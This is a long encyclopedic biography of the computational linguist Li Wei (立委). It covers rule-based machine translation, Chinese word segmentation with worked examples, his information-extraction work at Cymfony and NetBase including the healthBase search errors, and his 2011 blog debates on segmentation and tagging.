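# Li Wei (立委): computational linguist, NLP chief scientist and blogger

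## Training in machine translation and linguistics, to 2001

Li Wei (李维), known in English as Dr. Wei Li, is a computational linguist who has spent most of his career building language software for companies. He trained in machine translation in China and completed a doctorate in linguistics at Simon Fraser University, in Canada, in 2001. He then built language-analysis systems at Cymfony and NetBase, and later worked for Chinese AI companies. Chinese readers know him as 立委 (Liwei), the pen name he has blogged under for many years.

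He is hard to find by either name. 立委 is also the usual short form for a member of Taiwan's legislature, and Wei Li is among the most common names in computer science. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists more than 200 other people called Wei Li on its page for *Wei Li 0002*, a researcher at Huawei in Canada. Wei Li 0003, affiliated with NetBase, matches him by employer. Some of the others work close enough to his field to be confused with him, including one in the natural language processing department of the Chinese search company Baidu and another at the Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing.

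### How machines translate by rule

Natural language processing (NLP) means getting computers to analyse, extract information from, translate or produce human language. Machine translation is one of its oldest tasks, and for decades most systems were rule-based, meaning they worked from a dictionary and grammar rules that people wrote by hand. In *Applications and Problems of Chinese Phrase-Based Grammar in Machine Translation*, Zhan, Chang and Yu describe a Chinese-to-English system of this type. Its dictionary records which functions each word can have, and its rules state what phrases the words can form.

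A typical system of this kind translates in four steps. Suppose it is translating the English sentence "She bought three books in Beijing" into Chinese.

The program starts with dictionary lookup. It identifies "bought" as the past tense of the verb "buy" (买). "Books" may be the plural of a noun (书) or a form of the verb "to book" (预订). Lookup alone cannot determine which, so the program keeps both.

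The next step is parsing, in which a program called a parser works out the sentence's grammatical structure. "Bought" needs an object and "three" needs a noun, so "books" must be the noun. The parser can record its result as a dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. Here, "she" and "books" depend on "bought", and "three" depends on "books". The phrase "in Beijing" could attach to the buying or to the books, so the grammar needs a rule for preferring the first.

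The third step, transfer, turns the English structure into a Chinese one and replaces the English words with Chinese words. Chinese has no exact counterpart to the English past tense, so a transfer rule substitutes the particle 了, which marks a completed event. Another rule drops the plural and adds 本, the measure word that Chinese requires between a number and the word for "book".

Generation then puts the pieces into Chinese order, with the place before the verb and the particle after it. The result is 她在北京买了三本书, word for word "she in Beijing buy [completed] three [measure word] book".

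Much of the appeal of rule-based translation is that a linguist can trace a bad translation to a particular rule or dictionary entry and correct it. But somebody has to write every rule, a new rule can disrupt old ones, and a mistake in an early step carries through to all the later steps.

Statistical systems learn their behaviour from data instead. In 1990 a group at IBM published a method that treats translation as a problem of probability. Given a source sentence *s*, the program looks for the target sentence *t* with the highest probability *P*(*t* | *s*). By Bayes' rule that is the sentence that maximises

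*P*(*t*) × *P*(*s* | *t*).

The first factor measures how likely *t* is as a sentence of the target language, and the program estimates it from a large body of text in that language. The second measures how well *t* accounts for the source sentence, and the program estimates it from texts that already exist in both languages. The program puts places before verbs in Chinese because the Chinese texts in its data do, without anyone writing a rule for it. Neural systems, which came later, also learn from data, but use one large network instead of two separate estimates. Both approaches replace the linguist's rules and dictionaries with examples, so a bad translation can no longer be traced to a single line of grammar that someone could fix.

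### From translation to a linguistics department

After his training in China, Li earned his doctorate in a linguistics department, not a computer science department. He seems to have been working in industry already. Simon Fraser University's *Leveraging Linguistics* (2015) credits him with over 20 years of industry experience, which means he started in the mid-1990s at the latest, several years before he received the degree.

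That article covered a return visit in September 2015, when Li spoke to linguistics students about finding work. The university had named him one of its 50 Inspiring Alumni for its fiftieth anniversary. He told the students that the job market for computational linguists was not mature when he began, but that the growth of very large data sets had changed that. In his account, engineers could build the systems that store and retrieve text, but computational linguists were needed to build the applications that extract its meaning. He was by then a chief scientist who recruited linguists, so this was partly a pitch. Still, two of the job titles that Simon Fraser University reports, "computational grammarian" and "computational lexicographer", correspond to the two parts of a rule-based system, a grammar and a lexicon.

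### The border between words and sentences

Li's doctoral thesis is titled *The Morpho-Syntactic Interface in a Chinese Phrase Structure Grammar*. A phrase structure grammar formally states which units can combine into larger ones. Judging by its title, the thesis is about how such a grammar of Chinese should handle the border between morphology (how words are built) and syntax (how words combine into sentences).

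A computer program seldom has trouble with that border in English, because a space usually marks the end of a word, but Chinese is written without spaces between words. Liu (2002), in *汉语词法分析和句法分析技术综述*, a survey from the year after Li's thesis, lists this among the features that make Chinese awkward to analyse, and adds that, judged by form alone, Chinese has no unit "word". Chinese words also change their form very little or not at all, so a word looks the same whatever its role in the sentence, and no outward sign marks the main verb. A Chinese parser therefore lacks the considerable help that an English parser gets from endings like "-ed" and "-s".

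Liu also warns against overstating the difference. He sees no reason to build a separate system of analysis for Chinese, since the techniques in use are not fundamentally different from those for other languages. In line with this view, a program usually divides the text into words first, a step called word segmentation, and then parses it much as it would parse English. This method depends on the text having identifiable words.

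Chinese has a large class of separable verbs (离合词), which consist of a verb part and an object part that other words can separate. LibreTexts' *Lesson 5 Grammar Separable verbs*, a textbook chapter for learners, notes that they could simply be called verb-object phrases. The language-teaching site italki gives the example 洗澡, "to take a bath". 洗 means "wash" and combines freely with other nouns, as in 洗手, "wash one's hands", and 洗脸, "wash one's face". Speakers use 洗 and 澡 together so often that the pair has become a two-syllable verb, though other words can still come between them.

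Linguists disagree about whether 洗澡 is basically a phrase that has become a word or a word whose parts can be separated. Neither process looks regular enough to state as a general rule, and a third option is to list both uses in the dictionary without deriving one from the other. The choice has practical consequences for anyone writing a program's dictionary, which must contain either one entry or two.

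### A worked example: 洗澡

Suppose a segmentation program has a dictionary containing 洗澡 ("bathe"), 洗 ("wash"), 澡盆 ("bathtub") and 盆 ("basin"). It uses a simple and common method, working from left to right and taking the longest dictionary word that fits at each point. The table shows how it splits three sentences.

| Sentence | Meaning | Cut by the program |
|---|---|---|
| 他洗澡 | He bathes | 他 / 洗澡 |
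| 他洗了一个舒服的澡 | He had a comfortable bath | 他 / 洗 / 了 / 一 / 个 / 舒服 / 的 / 澡 |
| 他正在洗澡盆 | He is washing the bathtub | 他 / 正在 / 洗澡 / 盆 |

The first sentence causes no difficulty. The parser receives a pronoun and a verb, and the dictionary supplies "bathe".

In the third, the program has wrongly treated 洗澡 as one word. This leaves the parser with a verb meaning "bathe", which takes no object, and an unattached noun meaning "basin". The right cut is 洗 / 澡盆, because the sentence needs a verb that can take the last noun as its object. But that evidence is syntactic, and the segmentation program finishes before parsing begins. A statistical segmenter would probably get this right, since it can learn from context which cut is more likely.

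No segmenter can do the same for the second sentence, which is already segmented correctly. Five other words stand between 洗 and 澡, so they cannot be segmented as one word, and the system cannot match them to the entry for "bathe". The parser finds the ordinary verb "wash" with the object 澡, a noun that hardly occurs outside this expression. A translation system using that parse would produce something like "He washed a comfortable bath".

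One solution is always to separate 洗 and 澡, even when they are adjacent. All such sentences then get the same verb-object structure, but no single word means "bathe", and the same policy would break up compounds that really are single words. *Parsing Through Boundaries in Chinese Word Segmentation* (2025) compares splitting compounds with keeping them whole. Cutting into the smallest meaningful units helps where a task needs fine grammatical distinctions, though it can make whole words hard to recover. Keeping compounds whole gives the parser more coherent material. The paper leaves open whether it is legitimate to split verb-object compounds, but states plainly that the choice changes the syntactic analysis. Researchers still study these verbs, and Kao devoted a doctoral thesis to them, *Word Internal Structure in Chinese* (2024).

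The alternative is to put word formation and syntax in one grammar, as the title of Li's thesis does. Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar (HPSG) suits this approach because it stores most grammatical information in the dictionary entries of individual words. It also describes word structure, sentence structure and meaning in parallel, so no level has to be finished before the next begins. Linguists who later analysed separable verbs in HPSG, and who cite Li's thesis, have the verb half select the specific noun that forms the other half.

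To handle 洗澡, the dictionary has two entries for 洗. The ordinary one means "wash" and accepts any suitable noun phrase as its object. The special one, for the expression "take a bath", accepts only an object whose main noun carries the identifier 澡. In the second sentence, the parser first builds the noun phrase 一个舒服的澡, "a comfortable bath". A phrase inherits the identifier of its main noun, so this one meets the special entry's requirement, however many modifiers separate 洗 from 澡. "Comfortable" stays attached to "bath", and a transfer rule can then produce "had a comfortable bath".

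The same two entries also handle the bathtub example. The main noun there is 澡盆, whose identifier is not 澡, so the special entry doesn't match and the ordinary "wash" applies. The program doesn't have to decide in advance whether 洗澡 is a word in this sentence, because parsing determines where the words divide.

In some separable verbs, each half carries a recognisable part of the meaning, as "bath" does here. In others, the meaning belongs to the whole expression, and the HPSG analysis stores all of it with the verb. Someone has to decide which kind each verb is and write its entry accordingly.

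That is slow work, and the vocabulary is large. Verb-object compounds and two related types make up 83 percent of two-part Chinese compound verbs, though far from all of them separate. Without prior segmentation, the parser also has to consider more possible combinations for every sentence. A separate segmentation step is quick and usually right, which partly explains why most of the field kept it and why Li was still arguing against it on his blog years later.

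## Language-analysis systems at Cymfony and NetBase

Li joined Cymfony, a language-software company near Buffalo, New York, before finishing his doctorate. NIST's *Proceedings* (1999), the US standards institute's record of a question-answering test that November, list him as co-author of Cymfony's paper with Rohini Srihari, who worked at both Cymfony and the State University of New York at Buffalo. The two were still publishing from Cymfony in 2003. In the journal version of their paper *InfoXtract* (Srihari, Li and colleagues, 2008), both gave addresses at Janya, a company in nearby Amherst. Li, Osofsky and Bajaj's *Method and apparatus for frame-based search* (2015), a NetBase patent, was filed on 21 July 2008, so Li had probably moved to that company, in Mountain View, California, by then. In 2015 Simon Fraser University gave his title there as chief scientist.

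Cymfony and NetBase both built systems for information extraction, not translation. Information extraction turns free text into records of facts such as who did what, when and where. An extraction system can use the same dictionary lookup and parsing as a rule-based translator, but it then fills in a record instead of building a sentence in another language.

### Textract and the TREC-8 test

Cymfony's engine in 1999 was Textract. Srihari and Li describe a three-level design in *A Question Answering System Supported by Information Extraction*. The lowest level, named-entity tagging, labels each name or quantity in a text by type. The research standard of the time had seven types (person, organisation, location, time, date, money and percentage), and Textract added many more, including age, length, product and phone number. The second level links entities, for instance a person to an employer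 or spouse. The third extracts events. From a sentence about the death of the chemist Julian Hill, it produces a record with the predicate "die", the argument "Julian Hill", the time "Sunday" and the location "Hockessin, Del."

Cymfony used only the lowest level in the 1999 question-answering track of the eighth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-8), the first large-scale evaluation of systems that return answers instead of lists of documents. For each of 200 questions, a program searched a fixed collection of documents and returned up to five passages, with the most likely answer first. One category limited answers to 50 bytes, or about 50 characters, and another to 250 bytes.

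Srihari and Li give the example question "Who won the 1998 Nobel Peace Prize?" The program determines that the answer should be a person and keeps "won", "1998", "Nobel", "Peace" and "Prize" as keywords. A search engine fetches the most promising documents, perhaps 200, and the tagger marks the entities in them. The program then looks for sentences that contain a person's name as well as the keywords. It ranks them first by how many different keywords they contain, then by how closely the keyword order follows the question, and finally by whether the main verb matches exactly or only in a variant form.

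The tagger combined machine learning with rules, but people wrote all the rules for working out the type of answer. Another example is "What costume designer decided that Michael Jackson should only wear one glove?" "What" is little help on its own, and its fallback rule accepts any proper name. Textract's shallow parser, which finds basic phrases without analysing the whole sentence, groups "what costume designer" into one noun phrase. "Designer" is on a hand-made list of words for people, so the program looks for a person.

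The track scored systems by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A question earns 1 if the first answer is right, 1/2 if the first right answer is in second place, 1/3 if it is in third, and so on. It earns 0 if none of the five is right. The system's score is the average over all *N* questions:

MRR = (1/*N*) × (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + … + 1/*r*ₙ),

where *r* is the position of the first right answer to each question, and a question without one adds nothing. Take a test of four questions, in which the right answer comes first, second, fourth and not at all. The score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0) / 4, or about 0.44.

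Srihari and Li report an "accuracy" of 66.0 percent, presumably a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.660. Each question scores at most 1, so a system with that MRR must have had a right answer among its five for at least 66 percent of the questions. Its first answer could have been right for as few as 32 percent, if its second was right for all the others.

Cymfony scored higher than some much larger organisations. Southern Methodist University's system, the closest rival whose score appears in NIST's abstracts, got 55.5 percent on short answers and 64.5 percent on long ones. Xerox and AT&T each found correct short answers to about 45 percent of the questions, so their MRRs in that category can't have been much above 0.45. The abstracts don't include a ranking, but Cymfony was probably at or near the top.

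This was good evidence for the tagger, because over 80 percent of the questions asked for a named entity. The test also favored the system because the collection contained an answer to every question. Srihari and Li acknowledged that a question-answering site on the open web would have no such guarantee. They also listed "why" and "how" questions as harder, and noted that Textract did not yet parse whole sentences. If a sentence named both the winner of the prize and the official who presented it, the program would find two people next to the same keywords and have no grammatical basis for choosing between them.

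Srihari and Li planned to solve this at the event level. "Which companies did Microsoft acquire in 1999?" and "Which companies were acquired by Microsoft in 1999?" would become the same template, with "acquire" as the predicate, Microsoft as the first argument and an unknown company as the second. The program would turn the documents into templates of the same form and find answers by matching them against the question's template. Srihari and Li were still working on how to match a question to a document that used a different verb for the same event.

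### Rules and learning in InfoXtract

By 2003 Cymfony's engine had been renamed InfoXtract and had a much longer chain of modules. In *InfoXtract*, Srihari, Li and colleagues call it a hybrid of grammar and machine learning, and describe finding the right balance between the two as a major aim of the design.

All the modules work on one shared data structure, a list of small trees that represents the text. Whatever method a module uses, it can do only three things to that list: add or remove a label, group several items into a larger one, or link two items by a relation. This common format let Cymfony combine hand-written and learned modules in one pipeline.

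The engine used hand-written grammars to build phrases and link verbs to their subjects and objects. It used machine learning to restore normal capitalization to text that arrived all in upper case, as some intelligence reports did. Other modules combined the two methods, for instance to tag names and decide which expressions refer to the same person or thing. The engine could also learn new word lists and extraction rules from raw text, and people could edit these before adding them to the system. Machine learning suits names well because new ones appear every day, while the ways an English verb takes a subject and an object hardly change.

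Cymfony published its own accuracy figures. In a test of links between verbs and their subjects or objects, the program got 196 right and 13 wrong, added 10 that did not exist, and missed 31. Precision, the share of the output that is correct, was 196 out of 219, or 89.5 percent. Recall, the share of the real links that the program found, was 196 out of 240, or 81.7 percent. For relationships between entities, such as a person's employer, precision was 96 percent and recall 83 percent, but that test had only 58 relationships to find.

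Marketing and public relations firms used the engine through Brand Dashboard, a product that analysed several thousand electronic sources and reported how they described a brand. The engine was also used in intelligence, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory paid for part of the development. For this work, the program gathered what it found about a person into a single profile. In a sample profile of Mohamed Atta, one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001, it collected from news articles the description "ring leader" and a list of associates. It also gave his age as 29, 33 and 34, and his origins as the United Arab Emirates, Spain, Hamburg and "Egyptian", so an analyst still had to work out which were true.

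### Trees and frames at NetBase

NetBase's engine still matched templates, but it matched them against fully parsed text. In the 2008 patent application, Li and colleagues define a frame as a concept with a set of roles and a set of linguistic rules. When text satisfies one of the rules, the program makes a filled-in copy of the frame. A user can then search for all the copies, or only those with a particular word in a particular role. The company received a further patent on the method, *Method and apparatus for frame-based search and analysis* (2024), with the same three inventors.

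Li explained how the engine worked in a talk on 8 August 2012. The published text, *Overview of Natural Language Processing (NLP)* (Li, 2012), describes two components, a parser and an extractor. The parser goes through each sentence in several passes, from shallow analysis to deep, and produces a dependency tree. The extractor's rules look for particular patterns in the tree and use what they find to fill in a frame.

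His example is the sentence "Apple launched iPhone 4s last month". An early pass would typically group "iPhone 4s" into one unit and "last month" into another, and later passes would link them to the verb. In the finished tree, "Apple" is the logical subject (the one who acts) of "launched", "iPhone 4s" is the logical object, and "last month" is an adverbial that gives the time.

The extractor then needs a rule for product launches. In words, it might be: find the verb "launch" with a company as its logical subject and a product as its logical object. The sentence fits, so the program creates a product-launch record. With plausible names for the columns, the result looks like this:

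| In the sentence | In the tree | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| launched | main verb | Event: product launch |
| Apple | logical subject | Company: Apple |
| iPhone 4s | logical object | Product: iPhone 4s |
| last month | adverbial of time | Date: last month |

The tree saves a lot of rule-writing. In "The iPhone 4s was launched by Apple last month", the names have changed places, but Apple is still the logical subject, so the same rule works. A rule that matched strings of words would need a second version. The rule should not create a record from "Apple launched a lawsuit last month", because a lawsuit is not a product.

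Product managers decided what customers needed to know, and therefore which columns each frame should have. Li's team checked that the request was feasible, then developed the rules and dictionaries on a sample of texts. It also used machine learning for classification and clustering. The system stored its findings sentence by sentence so that users could check them against the source. A later step combined related findings, for instance by recognising that "IBM" and the company's full name refer to the same firm, or that "it" refers to an iPhone mentioned earlier.

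### The healthBase errors

In September 2009, NetBase opened healthBase, a free medical search site where the public could try its technology. Users could enter a condition and get lists of its treatments, causes and complications. Search Engine Land's *NetBase Debuts Semantic Search Showcase With HeathBase* presented the site as a demonstration of the company's platform, which NetBase said used "deep linguistic parsing" to read every sentence.

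Within a day, people were sharing the site's mistakes. *Semantic fail* (2009), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes some of the worst. The site listed "Jew" as a cause of AIDS, and offered alcohol and coarse salt as treatments for Jews. A company representative traced the first result to a Wikipedia sentence about a seventh-century king who accused the Jews of "aiding the Muslims". The representative explained that the site "was not configured to distinguish" the disease AIDS from the verb "aids".

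This is the same kind of ambiguity as "books" the noun and "books" the verb, and resolving it is one of the main purposes of a parser. In the Wikipedia sentence, "aiding" has an object and can only be a verb. Either the parser misclassified it or, as the company's wording suggests, the search program did not use the parser's analysis. It is unclear how much of healthBase was Li's own work, but in the 2012 talk he proudly described a similar product, saying that a search for "heart attack" returns an organised package of procedures, drugs, operations and doctors' names.

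NetBase apologised and told the technology site TechCrunch that the offensive results were "far in the minority". Stoil reported in *Feeling a bit Jewish have some Dr Pepper* that the site soon returned no results for "Jew", "Muslim" or "Catholic", though some odd results remained days later. Blocking words hid the problem without correcting the analysis. One commenter on Language Log found that "Jew" no longer appeared in the site's list of causes of AIDS, but that the list now included "Ivorian air strikes".

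Dropping Wikipedia seems to have helped more. Jens Tellefsen, a NetBase vice president, told Information Today's *NetBase Launches Free Semantic Search Demo Site* (2009) that the company had removed it and added filters. He also stressed that healthBase was a showcase, and that when NetBase worked for professional customers, it had complete control over which texts the system searched. By 16 September, two weeks after the launch, NEJM's *News Flash* (2009), on the medical journal's HIV blog, found most results "much more plausible".

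Some errors did not come from stray encyclopedia pages. At Information Today's request, the professional searcher Stephanie Ardito tested the site on ordinary medical questions. The results for swine flu seemed fine. But a search for "stress" brought up oxidative stress, a chemical process in cells, and the site listed surgery as a treatment for high blood pressure because of articles about operations for obesity. *HCIR Better Than Magic* (2009), a post on The Noisy Channel, a search specialist's blog, repeated the verdict "hit-or-miss" and agreed that the hits were great. These examples can't establish an error rate, because people chose them for being funny or alarming, and NetBase gave no figure to support "far in the minority".

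### Why people like a product

By 2012 Li was concentrating on what consumers write about brands on social media. He said most competing systems sorted comments into positive and negative and counted them. NetBase did this too, but Li argued that the totals were of limited use to a business because it could not learn from them what to change. The NetBase frame for opinions therefore also had columns for who made the comment, what it was about, how strong the opinion was, which feature it concerned, and the reason for it.

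He gave the iPhone 4s as an example. A count might show only that most comments about the phone were favourable. The fuller record would give Apple something to act on by showing that people loved the phone's online speed and were annoyed that it did not support Flash, then a common format for web video. Li said deep parsing made such detail possible and called it a competitive advantage over almost every other company in the business, though he offered no comparative test.

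When an audience member asked about sarcasm, Li conceded that it was "tough" for every system, including his own. NetBase had rules for a few recognisable patterns. For example, the program did not count "Thank you for hurting my feelings" as praise, because nobody would be thankful for that. Li thought research on other kinds of sarcasm was far from practical use. He also argued that sarcasm was rare enough in large collections of text that missing it often made no statistical difference.

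That is reasonable for a national total, but much less so for a small group of comments about one feature in one week, where a few sarcastic posts could change the result. Li made the general point a year later in a paper with two NetBase colleagues. *Mining Public Opinions from Chinese Social Media* (Li, Tang and Li, 2013) says that users want to cut big data into small pieces, by day, hour or even minute, and that this exposes errors that the volume of data had hidden.

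The 2013 paper describes a Chinese version of the engine and gives an example of what parsing adds. Many sentiment programs treat a text as a "bag of words", recording which words occur but ignoring how they fit together. The sentence 谷歌比雅虎强老鼻子啦 means roughly "Google is miles better than Yahoo". Its bag of words contains two companies and one compliment, but doesn't show which company is being praised. A parser can identify Google as the subject of the comparison.

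It is also the closest thing to an outside measurement of NetBase's accuracy. According to the Chinese abstract, a third party tested the alpha version and found precision of about 80 percent ("over 80%" in the English abstract), meaning that roughly one extracted opinion in five was wrong. The abstracts do not name the tester. They describe recall only as comparable to that of the English system, with no figure for either.

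The English system nevertheless had large customers. Simon Fraser University, in an article on Li's 2015 visit, named Coca-Cola, Pizza Hut, Taco Bell and Procter & Gamble, and reported that clients were spending millions of dollars a year on the system. The article profiled a successful graduate, and this information probably came from Li. Still, companies of that size had alternatives, so their spending is some evidence that they found the reports useful. It does not show how often the reports were right, and there appear to be no independent accuracy figures for the English system.

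## Blogs, Chinese AI companies and large language models, 2011 to 2026

While developing NetBase's engine, Li wrote publicly about the work. He posted as 立委 on ScienceNet (科学网), a Chinese site where scientists blog, and as liwei999 on 52nlp.cn, a Chinese group blog about NLP. He has also published on his own site, liweinlp.com, and on the messaging service WeChat. He reuses material across these outlets. For example, a 52nlp post from December 2011 ends with a link to the ScienceNet original.

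Some posts are lessons for newcomers, such as the text of his August 2012 talk on the NetBase engine. Li told readers that this text, with the sensitive parts removed, was more or less the white paper of the system he led. He treated such talks as chat that was gone once it was over, and this one survived because somebody recorded it. Other posts are shop talk, with emails from colleagues and his replies printed in their original mixture of Chinese and English.

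In an exchange that 立委 (2011) posted by mid-December, a friend in the field pointed to comments from readers who said they couldn't learn anything from the blog. Li had written that it shouldn't be too readable, since it held years of experience and young people ought to suffer a little for it. The friend answered that readers who had never built a real system wouldn't know where to start suffering. He also noticed a "hidden preamble" in Li's advice, which assumed a particular type of application in a particular domain. He suggested turning the blog into a series and eventually a book, as Wu Jun had done with *The Beauty of Mathematics* (数学之美), which approached NLP through statistics. Li said any lack of clarity was because he didn't have enough time.

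He was spending that time on Chinese, "day and night", with a couple of European languages on the side. He thought that few people had his experience and that he could build a much more powerful system than those in use. A commenter on the post pointed out that many groups in China and abroad were already working on Chinese.

### Why Li thought segmentation was nearly finished

Li told the same friend that the friend's work had almost ended word segmentation as a scientific area. A reader asked whether the friend was Jin Guo and the work was his paper *Critical Tokenization and its Properties*. If so, Li's remark is easier to understand, because that paper describes segmentation ambiguity in precise mathematical terms.

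With a dictionary that contains 洗澡 ("bathe"), 澡盆 ("bathtub") and each single character, the string 洗澡盆 from the bathtub sentence can be cut in three ways: 洗澡 / 盆, 洗 / 澡盆 and 洗 / 澡 / 盆. Cutting either of the first two once more gives the third, but neither of the first two can be cut into the other. Guo calls a segmentation "critical" if it cannot be produced by cutting a coarser one further, so the first two are critical. He also proved that, with a dictionary of this kind, a boundary is unambiguous exactly when all the critical segmentations share it.

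A program can therefore use the theory to find where the real choices lie, but not to decide which choice is right, since that depends on the rest of the sentence. Li concluded that the remaining problem belongs to the parser, which is reasonable if one accepts this result.

### The three "myths"

On 28 and 29 December 2011, Li published three posts, each attacking what he called a myth (迷思) about processing Chinese. The myths were that word segmentation is a problem peculiar to Chinese, that parsing requires part-of-speech tagging first, and that major progress has to wait for a theoretical breakthrough in Chinese grammar.

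Li Wei sent the series to an old friend and fellow specialist, whom he calls G, and G phoned to say it had made him furious. G thought it dismissed all of Chinese NLP and would mislead beginners. Li Wei was delighted by the reaction and published the argument that followed (立委, 2011). He said he was overcorrecting on purpose, because other people had already misled the young.

In the debate over segmentation, Li had apparently used the phrase "People's Republic of China" to show that English, too, has units longer than the words between spaces. G objected that programs routinely find such names without a dictionary, from capital letters, the apostrophe and the preposition. Li granted that a name was a poor choice and offered "interest rate", in Chinese 利率. Nothing in the form of "interest rate" marks it as a unit, so a dictionary should list it in both languages. Li argued more generally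 that grouping characters into words is by nature no different from grouping words into phrases, and that a parser can do both.

Dong, Dong and Hao also wanted a change. Their 2010 paper, *Word Segmentation needs change*, proposed that segmentation should stop at single characters. A program would collect all the information about each character, and a separate morphological phase would then start combining the characters. That still leaves a phase between the characters and the syntax, whereas Li was prepared to put everything into the parser.

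G accepted that a parser could absorb segmentation, but objected that many programs have no parser. He said a search engine like Baidu's has to cut text into words and does no further processing after that. Li answered that his posts assumed a system built around a parser. This was another unstated assumption, and it limits his claim considerably, since most Chinese text processing in 2011 was of the kind G described.

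### Is a list of categories already a tag?

Part-of-speech tagging labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. A tagger usually picks one label based on the neighbouring words and passes it to the parser. Li claimed that the parser does not need this step. The dictionary supplies every category a word may have, and the parser selects the one that fits as it works out the sentence's structure. For example, a parser can identify "books" as a noun in "three books" this way.

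The case for waiting is that an early mistake is expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that a tagger labels 97 percent of words correctly and that its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all the words of a 20-word sentence right is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54.

In almost half of such sentences the parser would start from at least one wrong label, and a parser that treats its labels as final can't correct the error. But a parser that waits to choose labels has more possibilities to keep track of. Ten words with two possible categories each allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, although a good parser doesn't try them one at a time.

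G objected to Li's proposal, writing that if a word has two categories and the program attaches both, "That is tagging already." Other people, he argued, merely added that one label was right 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. G had built a rule-based parser and found this information useful, mainly for speed. His parser tried the likelier label first and tried the other only if it couldn't parse the sentence. With his figures, it would need an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 attempts per ambiguous word, compared with 1.5 if it chose the order at random.

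Li replied that tagging in the traditional sense is deterministic and relies on context. Copying categories from a dictionary is not deterministic and does not use context, so he thought G was changing the definition. He was right about the terminology, but G's parser did not commit to one label either, so G's method avoided the main criticism of tagging and kept the benefit of the statistics. Li's post had ended by recommending "a step and a half" (一步半), an approach that included a little simple tagging from context where it was convenient. He insisted only that later development should not depend on that tagging. By then the two men disagreed about how much tagging to do before parsing, and neither offered a test to show how much was best.

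They also differed over what the categories were. 学习, "to study", is the verb in 他学习汉语 ("He studies Chinese") but looks like a noun in 他的学习很好 ("His studies are going well"), so a traditional tagger would label it differently in the two sentences. G preferred a separate category for such words, similar to the English gerund. In Li's system 学习 was "a verb, only a verb (or logical verb)", and the grammar presumably had to let some verbs stand where a noun normally would. Li's approach helps information extraction because the person who studies can be the logical subject of 学习 in both sentences, so one rule can find him.

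Linguists were arguing about the same words. Shen Jiaxuan had proposed in those years that Chinese verbs are a kind of noun, nearly the reverse of Li's solution. Zhan Weidong's *计算机句法结构分析需要什么样的词类知识* (2013), an article on what a parser needs to know about word classes, suggests that both sides expected the classes to capture too much. Zhan argues that a class describes where a word can occur, but that no set of classes describes this completely. He recommends recording finer properties for each word, including which words it can combine with and where it can stand in a whole tree, not just next to one neighbour. The entry for 学习 could then note that it takes an object and can also follow 的, whatever its class. Zhan's position gives Li some support, since no single label from a tagger could carry so much information, but it also requires far more dictionary work.

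### A partial agreement

G was less hostile than his telephone call suggested. He passed the exchange to M, a young researcher who planned to work on segmentation, and told him that Li "has a point as an experienced practitioner" and that it was time to concentrate on parsing. He joked that he was recommending Li's blog in place of his own doctoral thesis.

In his reply, which Li (2011) also posted, M explained that the number of possible trees for a sentence grows exponentially with its length. Segmentation and tagging can be seen as ways to rule out some of those trees early, and the designer of a system has to decide when to do so. Beginners take for granted a pipeline that segments, tags, groups words into phrases and then parses. M observed that researchers had noticed its drawbacks and had published many papers in the previous five years on learning two of these steps jointly. Some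 had tried this with segmentation and parsing in Chinese, which he found promising. He agreed with G, however, that most applications used only shallow analysis and that an accurate segmenter or tagger was valuable in itself.

Li was surprised that anyone took him for an opponent of pipelines. On 30 December he wrote that he was "all for it", because pipelines were a proven way to build software in modules. His NetBase parser, which processed each sentence in several passes, was also a pipeline. He wanted to balance that structure with a principle of leaving ambiguity untouched, and admitted that the relationship between the two was hard to explain. He plausibly meant that each pass should resolve only what is certain at that stage and leave all other options open for later passes.

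The outside test of NetBase's Chinese system covered the whole product, and nobody tested the same system with a conventional tagger running first, so the result can't settle the argument with G.

### Church's pendulum

G doubted that argument would settle which school of grammar was right. He wrote that none had achieved a large-scale success, and that it remained to be seen which one "eventually casts a bigger shadow". In most of the field, though, statistical methods had dominated grammar-based ones for years.

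In his essay *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), published two months before the myth posts, Kenneth Church of Johns Hopkins University describes how this happened. He calls the approach that starts from rules and linguistic theory "rationalism" and the one that starts from data "empiricism". He cites an analysis of 16,500 computational linguistics papers that dates the shift to empiricism to 1988 and traces it to two papers, one of them his own. He writes that the empiricists had wanted to make room for their interests, and that "now there is no longer much room for anything else".

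The complaint carried more weight coming from the winning side than it would have from a grammar writer. Church was worried about students who would need other tools once the easy gains from statistics had run out. In machine translation, for example, the builders of statistical systems began, for practical reasons, with simple methods that ignored sentence structure. They gradually became more willing to use syntax because it connects words that are far apart, such as the two halves of 洗澡 in the Chinese for "He had a comfortable bath".

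Church and Li both wanted a larger role for linguistics. Church wrote about what a research community teaches and publishes, while Li criticized working habits, including linguists' belief that Chinese needed a new theory of grammar.

Church expected the next generation to rebel by returning to rationalism. It did rebel, but by taking up deep neural networks, another form of empiricism, as Church and Liberman explain in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (2021). They recall that the field's main conferences had very few statistical papers in 1990, and observe that the next fashion usually begins in a community that looks marginal.

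Few people could have been confident of this in 2011, or even in 2015, when deep learning reached the main NLP conferences. That year, the Stanford researcher Christopher Manning noted in his essay *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* that the gains in language had been modest. Errors in speech and image recognition had suddenly fallen by 25 or 50 percent, and Manning thought such leaps might be possible only in tasks of that kind.

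### From parsers to large language models

After his 2015 visit to Simon Fraser University, Li left NetBase and went to work for Chinese AI companies. He also seems to have written a book, as his friend had urged. AbeBooks lists a 228-page introduction to NLP in question-and-answer form, which the Commercial Press published in Beijing in May 2020. This is probably 《自然语言处理答问》 ("Questions and Answers on Natural Language Processing"), by Li and Guo Jin. Guo Jin is the Chinese form of the name that the blog's reader had guessed. According to the bookseller's description, language is the next breakthrough for AI after images and speech.

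By that time neural networks had weakened one argument for rule-based systems. The older statistical methods often needed thousands of examples labelled by hand, so a defender of rules could reply that writing rules was no more work. The new networks learned most of what they needed from unlabelled text. DataFunTalk's *NLP Evolution*, a summary of a talk by an unnamed speaker, shows how an advocate of parsing could respond. The speaker concedes that rule-based systems have their own bottleneck, because they need highly skilled people to write the code, and proposes letting a program write most of the rules.

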